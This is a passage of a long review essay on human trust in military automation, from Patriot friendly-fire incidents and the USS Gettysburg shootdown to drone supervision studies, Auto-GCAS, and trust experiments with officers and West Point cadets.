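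Overruling the computer would also have taken skill, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may never have acquired, rather than lost through disuse. The RAF board described the crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal called them newly trained. Both descriptions can be true, and if they are, the crew probably had little skill to lose. In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software that filters information can stop experts from using their expertise and beginners from acquiring it. The second problem seems to fit this crew better, and refresher training would not fix it, because such training restores skills that people once had.

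Teamwork can fade as well, because people who work through a computer talk to each other less and may be out of practice when they suddenly need to. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed help from people outside the battery who could see more of the sky, but could reach them only by relayed radio call.

### Eight months or thirty-one

Hawley and colleagues estimated how long Patriot operators took to qualify. A US officer could take charge of a battery's engagements after about eight months, half of it on-the-job training. An enlisted assistant took about nine months, including a 19-week course, more than half of which covered maintenance.

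Israel used the same weapon but took at least 31 months to qualify an officer. Candidates started as junior assistants who watched engagements under supervision. The best later trained as officers, then spent another year in the unit before they could join a crew that responded to real alerts. Anyone who failed a periodic examination came off alert duty automatically. American air traffic controllers, who do a comparable job without weapons, took between 28 and 40 months to gain full certification.

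Hawley and colleagues write that research on expertise puts the minimum for an entry-level expert in a complex activity at about 5,000 hours of practice. A trainee who did nothing but practice for 40 hours a week would accumulate roughly 1,400 hours in eight months. The kind of practice also matters, and much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues watched was closer to free play, in which soldiers ran through a scenario with nobody to tell them why a decision had been good or bad.

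These comparisons show that the US Army prepared its operators unusually quickly, but not that longer preparation would have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The report gives no error rates for Israeli crews, and some of Israel's 31 months were spent on general training for officers. Controllers and airline pilots also learn from real flights every working day. Hawley and colleagues cautioned that neither organisation necessarily had the right answer.

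To prepare crews for unreliable automation, they wanted the Army to test Patriot until it failed, be "brutally honest" with crews about the results and then expose crews to those failures in training. An operator would learn to trust the system in some situations and question it in others, which they call situation-specific trust. For example, she might accept a ballistic missile label but doubt an anti-radiation missile label on a track approaching a friendly airfield. This is a better goal than a general level of trust, because the same software can be reliable in one situation and unreliable in another during the same shift.

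Training operators to judge when to trust the system is also hard. The Defense Science Board recommended training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warned that if trainers simply added the surprises of 2003 to their scenarios, crews would learn them as another drill, while the next war would bring different ones. They also doubted whether even well-prepared operators could make such fine judgements about trust in combat, and called for experiments to find out.

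Hawley reviewed 20 years of human factors work on Patriot in 2007, and in 2017 he was still writing about which of the system's problems the Army had fixed. An upgrade in 2013 replaced the operators' monochrome screens with large colour touchscreens, and another in 2018 improved target identification, partly to reduce friendly fire. Neither upgrade would by itself give crews more practice at doubting the computer.

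### Was trust the cause?

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and trust was only part of one of them. The table lists the main possible factors. Some of the judgements in its last column are the board's, and the rest are inferences from the board's findings.

| Explanation | What the inquiry found | Would fixing it alone have saved the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
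| The Tornado's transponder | A fault that the aircrew did not know about, probably in the power supply | Yes |
| Missing codes at the battery | The crew could send encrypted (Mode 4) queries but had no codes for unencrypted (Mode 1) ones | Only if the transponder could still answer Mode 1 |
| Classification criteria | Too broad for the threat from Iraq | Probably |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a misclassified aircraft | Probably, if they had required another check |
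| Communications | No access to the widest picture of the airspace | Quite possibly |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Probably, if the crew had waited |

The case for blaming the transponder is good. The board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command emphasised this cause and said the crew had followed existing procedures. The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame, and listed the transponder among several factors (Caplin 2004).

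But the Army had reason to know that transponders fail. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that the encrypted identification system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Crews should therefore have expected some friendly aircraft to fail to identify themselves. People supervise automatic systems partly to catch the errors a computer makes when a component fails. The broken transponder explains the computer's error, but we still need to explain why nobody caught it.

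The rules of engagement are a more serious alternative to trust as an explanation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed them, so a crew that doubted the label might also have fired if they thought the rules and their training required it. In that case, the people who wrote the rules and designed the training trusted the computer too much, and a questionnaire given to the crew would have missed this. This explanation is weaker for White's death, because Central Command said that soldiers had broken launch procedures. Without knowing which procedures, we cannot say whether trust in the computer contributed.

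The computer classified the Tornado from its flight path and its failure to answer identification signals. Poor communications left the crew with little other information, and a better link to headquarters would have helped them question the classification. FlightGlobal reported that operating alone had caused the system to misclassify the aircraft, but the board's account does not support this.

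The evidence on trust is weaker than the reports' confident language suggests. Nobody measured how much the crews trusted Patriot before they fired. Vane had already identified absolute trust as a problem when he asked for the study, which may have influenced what the researchers looked for. The researchers mention interviews, but their project summary does not list the crews who fired among the people they spoke to.

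There was also no comparison with crews who held their fire. To judge whether operators trusted Patriot too much, we would need to know how often it labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew refused to shoot, and the published reports don't give that number. If it happened 200 times, crews were mostly sceptical and the two shootdowns were rare lapses, but if it never happened, crews accepted every false label they saw.

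They do establish that the Army trained crews to trust the software, gave them little practice in recognising its mistakes and left them about a minute to do so. That justifies changing the training, even if nobody can say how much the crews' trust contributed to these deaths.

The task force proposed giving operators more involvement and control. This could help in a war like the one in Iraq, with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. But under a heavy missile attack, it could leave a crew with more decisions than they can make in time. The task force expected crews in future wars to face missiles and hostile aircraft together.

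### USS Gettysburg

A shootdown in the Red Sea shows what can go wrong when people are already in control. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. Its two aviators ejected when they saw the interceptor turn towards them, and both survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

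Identification equipment had failed again, this time on the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had taken over in the Combat Information Center as the jets were returning, and did not know about the malfunction. The aircraft appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. As in Kuwait, people drew conclusions from missing identification without knowing that the equipment was broken.

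Patriot's computer wrongly identified the Tornado as a missile, whereas on Gettysburg, if the press accounts are right, the equipment failed to mark the jets as friendly and people then misidentified them. This is closer to the case of the soldier who sees no icon on his map and assumes an enemy. Investigators still criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025), but they placed most of the blame on the commanding officer.

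He himself decided to fire, so Gettysburg already had the human control that the Defense Science Board had wanted for Patriot. The investigators found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had low situation awareness, and that his team could not help him regain it. Human control is of limited use if the person who has it does not know what is in the air or which of his instruments are working.

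Other explanations are possible, as in the earlier cases. The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had been failing for days. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the early-warning aircraft was having trouble with its radar. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had had little practice working with the people whose aircraft they were protecting.

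The Navy's brief public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up to correct a mistake). It leaves out the faulty equipment. In 2004, by contrast, Central Command stressed the Tornado's transponder. The fuller accounts describe both human and equipment failures in each accident, but readers who saw only these summaries could conclude that people caused one and a machine caused the other.

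People did not respond quickly to correct information either. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order. Too much trust in a computer cannot explain that delay, because by then people were getting correct information from each other.

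Afterwards the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. One fault was a software problem with identification equipment, which officials told The War Zone was not limited to cruisers. The watch team on Gettysburg could not have allowed for the fault in their equipment because nobody had told them about it.

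## 2005 to 2020: Unmanned vehicles, robots and automatic systems in aircraft

After 2003 the US Army planned for one soldier to supervise several drones and ground robots at once, possibly from a moving vehicle under fire, whereas a Patriot crew supervises one weapon system. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expected the job to pass from a few specially trained soldiers to many soldiers.

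Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that the American military's annual budget for robot research had grown from about $40 million to almost $1 billion in 20 years. In 2001, Congress had called for a third of combat ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Some of the money went to research on trust, because the plan would work only if soldiers were willing to let the machines operate without interference.

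### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers often estimate this with a simple formula called fan-out:

*vehicles = (time a vehicle can run unattended ÷ attention it needs each time) + 1*

If a drone can fly unattended for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can supervise four of them, a fan-out of four. If she distrusts the drones and checks each one after only two minutes, she can manage two, even though the drones are just as good. If she trusts them too much and leaves each one for ten minutes, she can in theory manage six, but each will spend four minutes of every cycle waiting for help or going wrong.

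The formula gives an upper limit, since it assumes that the vehicles need the operator's attention one at a time. In 2007 Cummings and her co-workers estimated that one operator could control four or five vehicles, or supervise up to 12, if automation did the routine navigation and steering.

The armed forces were still far from those figures in 2012. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, reviewed 53 publications for Canada's defence research agency and found that most unmanned vehicles still needed several people each. Giving an operator more vehicles generally increased workload and reduced situation awareness, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. Automation and better displays made up for some of the loss. Bray-Miners and colleagues recommended that the agency's new laboratory study teams operating real vehicles, because too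 little was known about either teams or real vehicles. They also found that researchers usually measured situation awareness, workload and task performance, but did not commonly measure trust, even though the fan-out calculation depends on it.

A NATO research group worked on the same problem. Draper and van Breda (2012) write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its report, that the group aimed to find ways for one operator to control several vehicles, including highly autonomous ones.

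### Help that comes and goes

Adaptive automation is one way to let a person supervise more vehicles. The machine takes over a task when the operator's workload rises, and leaves it to her when she can cope. The alternative is adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when to hand a task over.

An adaptive system needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe four, which designers can also combine:

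- A critical event, such as an incoming missile. Designers have to foresee the event.
- A drop in the operator's performance. This can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to measure.
- A physiological sign of strain. Sensors can detect one quickly, but nobody had shown that they worked reliably in the field.
- A model that predicts when operators will be overloaded. It treats all operators alike.

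The aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods had warned in 1994 that operators might be unable to predict what an adaptive system would do. This makes trust harder to calibrate, because an operator has to know whether the automation is on as well as how good it is. Adaptable automation avoids the surprise but gives a busy operator one more decision to make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested that early adaptive systems should ask permission, or warn the operator and let her refuse, but could act without permission to protect a crew's lives.

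Some evidence came from military staff. In a 1997 study by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, military air traffic controllers used software that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Their pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested the idea on robots in an Army-funded study. The 16 participants, paid adults aged 18 to 28, each ran twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. They had six seconds to identify each of the drone's 20 targets, and they had to restart or reroute the ground vehicle whenever it stopped. They also answered the radio when they heard their own call sign, and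 pressed the space bar if they saw an icon move on the map.

The last task measured awareness. In a preliminary experiment, 16 other people noticed only 35 per cent of the moves, and 13 per cent when a status bar flashed at the same time.

In a third of the missions, participants did everything by hand. In another third, software took over target identification at the halfway point (static automation). In the rest, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon moves by then (adaptive automation). The first two rows of the table show results after the halfway point.

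| | By hand | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Taking a task away from overloaded people clearly helped them. The advantage of adaptive over static automation is less convincing, and it was not statistically significant for the questions. For noticing icon moves, the paper gives the improvement as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another. The lower figure is about right, since each person noticed about seven of 16 moves with static automation and about nine of 16 with adaptive.

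Adaptation is unlikely to have caused even this difference. The software stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions, so participants got almost exactly the same help at the same moment in both conditions. Even if they had noticed every move in those four missions and performed as they did with static automation in the other 60, the adaptive average would have been 46.5 per cent, not 57.8. The rest of the gap must come from chance or from some difference that the paper does not describe. In a later simulation with several drones, published in 2013, people did not perform significantly better when the level of automation followed their performance than when it changed with time.

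Parasuraman and colleagues studied workload, using participants who stood in for soldiers, and did not measure trust. They report no mistakes by the target-recognition software, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have caught one. The study appeared in *Military Psychology*.

### Adding up the studies of robots

By 2011, researchers had run enough experiments on trust in robots for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Hancock, Billings and colleagues found 29 empirical studies for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), the journal version of their Army report. They could use 10 that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. For the group comparisons, they calculated *d*, the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8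 is large.

| What might affect trust | Correlation with trust (studies) | Effect in experiments, *d* (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| The robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's other attributes, such as its appearance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The environment, including the team and the task | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
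| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's performance matters most to trust, and that there was little evidence that the person's characteristics matter.

The first conclusion is plausible, since people in the dairy and camouflage experiments also lost trust in machines that made mistakes. But there is little evidence from robots. Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude decision aids, yet the appendices to the Army report show that the five performance studies with correlations included the journal version of Daly's experiment on software for directing fighters and a 1998 survey of pilots' opinions of cockpit automation. These two studies have the highest correlations. When the figures are averaged within each study, Daly's average is 0.62 and the pilot survey's is 0.86, while the other three studies together average −0.07.

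Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that only two experiments tested how a robot's performance affects trust by comparing groups. In one, people trusted more reliable robots more. The other mostly found that people trusted slow-moving robots more than fast ones, which is a finding about speed rather than reliability.

The second conclusion is no reason to think that students can stand in for operators. Its figure of −0.02 comes from two experiments that compared men with women and younger adults with older ones. Men and women hardly differed, while older adults trusted robots a good deal less. Neither experiment compared soldiers with civilians or experienced operators with beginners, and Hancock and colleagues list training and operational experience among the subjects that researchers had barely studied.

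The US Army paid for a summary of what was known about trust in robots, but hardly any of the evidence came from soldiers. The summary's appendices list how each study measured trust but not who took part. Many of the studies concerned social robots, including robots for the home and for helping older people look after their health. The most clearly military study was Daly's, which used students in place of operators.

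Soldiers' own views appear only in two anecdotes. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for the wounded. But soldiers in Iraq never used an armed robot called SWORD, because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it. Hancock and colleagues present this as a problem of trust, and recommend training that encourages trust in particular robots. But the soldiers' distrust was well calibrated, since the robot was armed and had moved when it shouldn't. Training them to trust it would have made things worse.

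### From a level to a process

By 2012 many engineers were using scales like Sheridan's ten levels to specify how autonomous a military system should be. That year the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using them, in a report called *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The Board argued that levels draw attention to the computer when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operators work together. A system also performs many functions, and the amount of human involvement differs between them and changes during a mission.

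The THAAD missile-defence system, for example, has high automation for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low automation for carrying the decision out, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. A single number therefore cannot describe how automated it is. The board wanted designers to consider which decisions to give to the machine and which to people at each level of command, how that division should change over the course of a mission, and what drawbacks each choice would have. It also thought that many of the difficulties in getting autonomous systems into service arose because operators and commanders did not trust the systems to work as intended.

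The board's advice is sensible for designers, but experimenters still need to describe what they varied. Rovira and colleagues needed some scheme of this kind to compare information automation with decision automation. A scale can usefully describe one function at one moment even if it is a poor specification for a whole weapon.

In *Trust in Automation*, a 2013 essay in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Robert Hoffman and colleagues also criticized researchers for treating trust as a state that a person reaches rather than a continuing process. They argued that an operator trusts a machine for some purposes while mistrusting it for others, and keeps revising her view as she and the machine change. They wanted designers to help her explore what the machine can and cannot do, so she could work out when to rely on it.

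Hancock and colleagues had noticed that almost all the studies they found asked participants about trust only once, after a single session with the robot. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, those studies recorded one moment in a process that continues for as long as someone uses the machine. But Hoffman and colleagues offered no experiment in their essay to show that exploration improves reliance, and some systems, such as an air-defence battery, are hard to explore safely.

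In *Human-centered command and control*, Cook and Smallman observed that the Pentagon was investing heavily in autonomy, and called support for the people who would supervise it "equally important but often neglected". Their complaint is about the design of equipment, so it could be true even if researchers had run plenty of experiments.

### Showing the operator the plan

Jessie Chen, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who also worked on the meta-analysis, looked for ways to help operators judge a machine's advice as it arrives. In 2014, she and her colleagues proposed that software should show its plan, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is. Researchers call this transparency. Chen's group based the three elements on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness.

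In an experiment that Joseph Mercado, Chen and others published in 2016, participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software proposed a first and a second choice of plan. The first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants saw the plans alone, with reasons, or with both reasons and uncertainty.

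The more information operators saw, the better they were at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. Seeing the software's reasons may have helped because operators did not have to work them out from the plan. For example, an operator who has just heard that the commander cares most about staying hidden can see that a route is wrong if the software shows that it chose the route because it was the fastest.

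Participants also trusted the software more when it showed them more information, although its advice was no more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues had found that an explanation could increase trust even in a bad aid, but their participants learned in general terms why the aid might make mistakes. Mercado's participants could check the reasons for each plan, and they became more selective as well as more trusting. However, they were stand-ins for drone crews, and the simulation gave them the information they needed to spot a bad plan. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked such information, and a display of the computer's reasons would mostly have repeated what they already believed.

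### A system that takes the controls

The best evidence from serving users in this period concerns an automatic system that acts without waiting for the pilot's approval. Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that a pilot may lose track of which way is up, or pass out from the forces in a hard turn. Richardson, Truong and colleagues report in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* that such crashes were the leading cause of lost F-16 fighters and pilots.

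The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began using it in its F-16s in September 2014, after decades of development. It fits the exception that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo had made for saving a crew's life.

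The obvious danger was that the system would act when nothing was wrong. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and an unwanted climb could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions.

As an invented example, if one flight in 50,000 would end in a collision and the system wrongly took over in one flight in 1,000, pilots would experience 50 nuisance activations for every life saved, and would probably switch the system off. The solution was to have it take over only at the last moment. An alert pilot who is diving on purpose will already have pulled up by then, so one who has not is probably in trouble.

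Nhut Ho, an engineer at California State University, Northridge, led a study of trust in the system from 2012 to 2014, before and during its introduction. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that his team sought out test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that let them see for themselves that the system worked. The finding about the manoeuvre matches Wiener and Curry's advice on cockpit automation.

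Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) also credited close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots, and thought that the system's design and testing had encouraged well-calibrated trust. They may be right, but the people they studied had helped to develop the system. Test pilots who have spent years removing nuisance activations from a system know its limits far better than pilots who first encounter it after it has been installed.

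Studies of operational pilots were therefore the more important test. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Those who found the system useful were much more likely to report using it, while ease of use mattered less. An earlier online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, possibly the same survey, included direct questions about trust. It linked trust to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and their situation. Differences between pilots therefore did seem to matter here, although a hasty reading of the meta-analysis would suggest otherwise. Both results are correlations from questionnaires, and pilots who already liked the system may have rated it highly on everything.

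Ho, Lyons and others also interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system developed after it entered service, and published results from the first year in 2017. Pilots generally trusted it, but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. Their trust grew when they heard that it had saved lives, and they tended to blame faults on hardware rather than the system's logic. The Air Force credited it with saving several pilots in its first few years. In the best-known case, shown in cockpit footage made public in 2016, a trainee passed out in a hard turn and the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive.

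Stories like this make the system's successes easy to remember, whereas participants in the camouflage experiments mostly remembered their aid's mistakes. Few pilots will ever need a rescue, so most must base their trust on other people's experience. Trust that rests on a few dramatic rescues could be too high, because pilots hear much less about what the system cannot do.

The researchers learned two things from the interviews that a short laboratory session would have missed. Pilots did not think an activation would harm their reputation, although the researchers had expected it might. The display cue that shows when the system is about to act could also change how pilots fly, for instance if they used it to judge how low they could safely go. In a separate comparison published the same year, Lyons and colleagues found that novice and experienced pilots trusted the system equally, but novices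 showed more potential for complacency.

This research is unusual because it combines serving military users, equipment in daily use and a risk of death. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again*, a paper on French fighter pilots, calls for this combination of real operators, real tools and real consequences. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to offer help on office computers, which he says had "zero shared intent with its users". Auto-GCAS is designed to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which is also what the pilot wants.

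It is much easier to agree on that than on whether a radar track is an enemy. The ground, like the milk pump, does not try to deceive anyone, and the system can locate it with an accurate map. The pilot also has nothing to decide in the final second, and may be unconscious, whereas an air-defence operator has to judge whether the system has labelled a track correctly. The pilots' experience suggests that air-defence operators would also value few false alarms and training that let them test the system. It does not show how well they would judge the labels, and no comparable study in those years followed air-defence crews as they got used to a new system.

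## 2018 to 2026: Experiments with aviators, cadets and officers

The F-16 pilots described a system they already flew with. Much of the research after 2018 concerned machines its participants knew less well, such as AI advisers, armed robots and new target-finding software, some of which existed only on paper. More of the participants wore military uniform than in the targeting experiments of the 2000s. Some researchers asked them how much they would trust a machine, while others recorded what they did when a machine offered help.

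### What officers say they would trust

In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the people responsible for integrating drones with ground forces trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when the troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed this. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, later ran an experiment on service members' trust in AI. He recounts the dispute in Brookings' *Trust but verify* (2024).

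Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which participants read about invented systems whose features vary at random. One participant might read about a lethal system that acts without human control, and another about a non-lethal one that a person supervises. The random variation lets the researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust. He varied nine features, according to *Trust but verify*, the Modern War Institute's printing of the same article. Service members were more willing to trust AI in strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and when people kept some control over it. They also cared about international oversight and about how the system would balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

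Lushenko called these considerations "tightly calibrated", by which he meant that participants weighed many features. Calibration usually means that a person's trust matches how reliable a system is. The systems here were invented and had no record of right and wrong answers, so nobody can say whether an officer trusted one too much. Lushenko also argued that his results contradict scholars who claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results are evidence against a claim about what service members believe, but not against one about how they act.

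Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned of a related gap, that officers may approve systems they do not trust. He considered this a serious problem. Such approval need not be irrational, since an officer might think a doubtful system better than none. But it means that questions about trust and approval can get different answers on the same form.

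*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on 14 interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots expected to treat a machine that was still developing somewhat as a parent treats a child. They would feel responsible for what it did, so they might still trust it after an unethical act, but they probably would not trust a mature machine that did the same. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, and they were not sure they could. In the camouflage experiments, by contrast, students distrusted an aid soon after they saw it make mistakes. The pilots may be more patient than the students, or they may have found it easier to be patient because the teammates they were asked about do not exist yet.

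For her doctoral thesis, *The facilitation of trust in automation*, Field (2020) interviewed British service personnel and a comparison group of seven civilians. She found more mistrust of technology that blurs the line between people and machines. A satellite navigation device that speaks its directions, for example, blurs that line more than one that only displays them. The finding matters to armed forces that hope to put human-like avatars in command centres. Submariners were the clearest in describing a sense of lost autonomy when automation took over a teammate's tasks. Field concluded that people's rigid attachment to their individual and group identities hinders trust. BAE Systems, which builds submarines, helped to fund the research.

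Field noticed that the sentiments people voiced in the interviews did not match the attitudes that seemed to underlie them. But this is her reading of the transcripts, and she did not watch anyone use a system.

### Operators and aviators at the controls

Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory at Fort Rucker, Alabama, watched people use automation. They wanted to know how tiredness affects drone operators' trust, and first needed a dependable way to raise or lower it. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tried to do this by changing the accuracy of a target-finding aid. Disuse was a practical concern because operators of the Army's Shadow drone sometimes land it by hand, even though its automatic landing system is highly reliable. Landing by hand involves a long checklist and more chances to make a mistake.

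The 22 participants were sergeants and staff sergeants qualified on the Shadow or the larger Gray Eagle, the kind of people who would use such an aid. They had about six years' experience on average. Each spent an hour in the Army's simulator, controlling a Gray Eagle's camera and looking for an important target in an area busy with civilians. Meanwhile, the aid flagged armoured personnel carriers and gave their positions. The operator had to check each alert and report whether a vehicle was really there before the alert disappeared. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

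This difference hardly affected trust. The two groups gave similar scores on two established questionnaires, one of them the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. (The report gives a test statistic of 3.0 for the checklist, which would mean a clear difference, but this is probably a misprint for 0.30, which fits the reported *p*-value of 0.77.) Wilson and colleagues had expected the groups to differ by one standard deviation, but the actual difference was less than a fifth of that.

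One possible reason is that each operator used only one version of the aid and so had nothing to compare it with. To judge its accuracy, operators would have had to count its mistakes while searching for their main target. Accuracy is also hard to judge from only a few alerts. If a 70 per cent accurate aid gives ten alerts, there is about a 15 per cent chance that it will make no more than one mistake and so appear at least 90 per cent accurate.

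COVID-19 restrictions also limited the study to 22 participants instead of the planned 34, so it had roughly a 60 per cent chance of detecting even the large difference the researchers expected.

Wilson and colleagues did find differences on two individual questions. Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. Accuracy also seemed to matter most to the most tired operators, and most participants had come to the laboratory after working more than 12 hours that day. These results are worth following up but are weak by themselves. With many questions, a couple may differ by chance, and dividing 22 people by accuracy and by three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four in each group on average. The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions, but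 their report doesn't include the results, so it doesn't show whether operators used the better aid more.

Ranes and colleagues, at the same laboratory, did report use of the automation. Their 17 Army aviators averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

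Aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. The aviators may also have missed the difference, because the experimenters lowered reliability by adjusting how quickly and how closely the automation responded, which is less obvious than a false alarm.

The type of task mattered more. When aviators' performance dropped, a prompt on the screen suggested turning the automation on. Aviators turned it on without a prompt for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continual adjustment, so automating them frees the most attention. Aviators left the automation on longer when they had turned it on unprompted than when they had followed a prompt.

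Automation improved the aviators' results. Each additional 10 percentage points of time on automatic was associated with about one more point on the task score. But automation did not make the work feel easier, probably because the aviators kept watching it.

Both studies compared accuracies of 70 and 90 per cent, using people qualified for this kind of work. The difference had no clear effect on trust in the first study or on use in the second. These results fit poorly with the conclusion of Hancock and colleagues that a robot's performance matters most to trust. Two such small studies cannot overturn that conclusion, but they suggest that operators may need more than an hour to learn how good a machine is.

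### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to test whether future officers would abandon a correct answer because an AI contradicted it. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and the 236 who finished received a tiny bonus on their course marks.

The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries designed to test how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. In the version published in 2024, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.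 For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten trials with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features obscured. The first five were easier because participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. In the harder five, one feature could be completely hidden.

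In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and could then keep their answer or change it. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right half the time, regardless of the description. In the ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

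On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent, which they call algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets were less biased towards the machine but just as averse to it, though the first conclusion is better supported than the second.

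### What the percentages count

According to the paper, these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials does not fit that description. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice.

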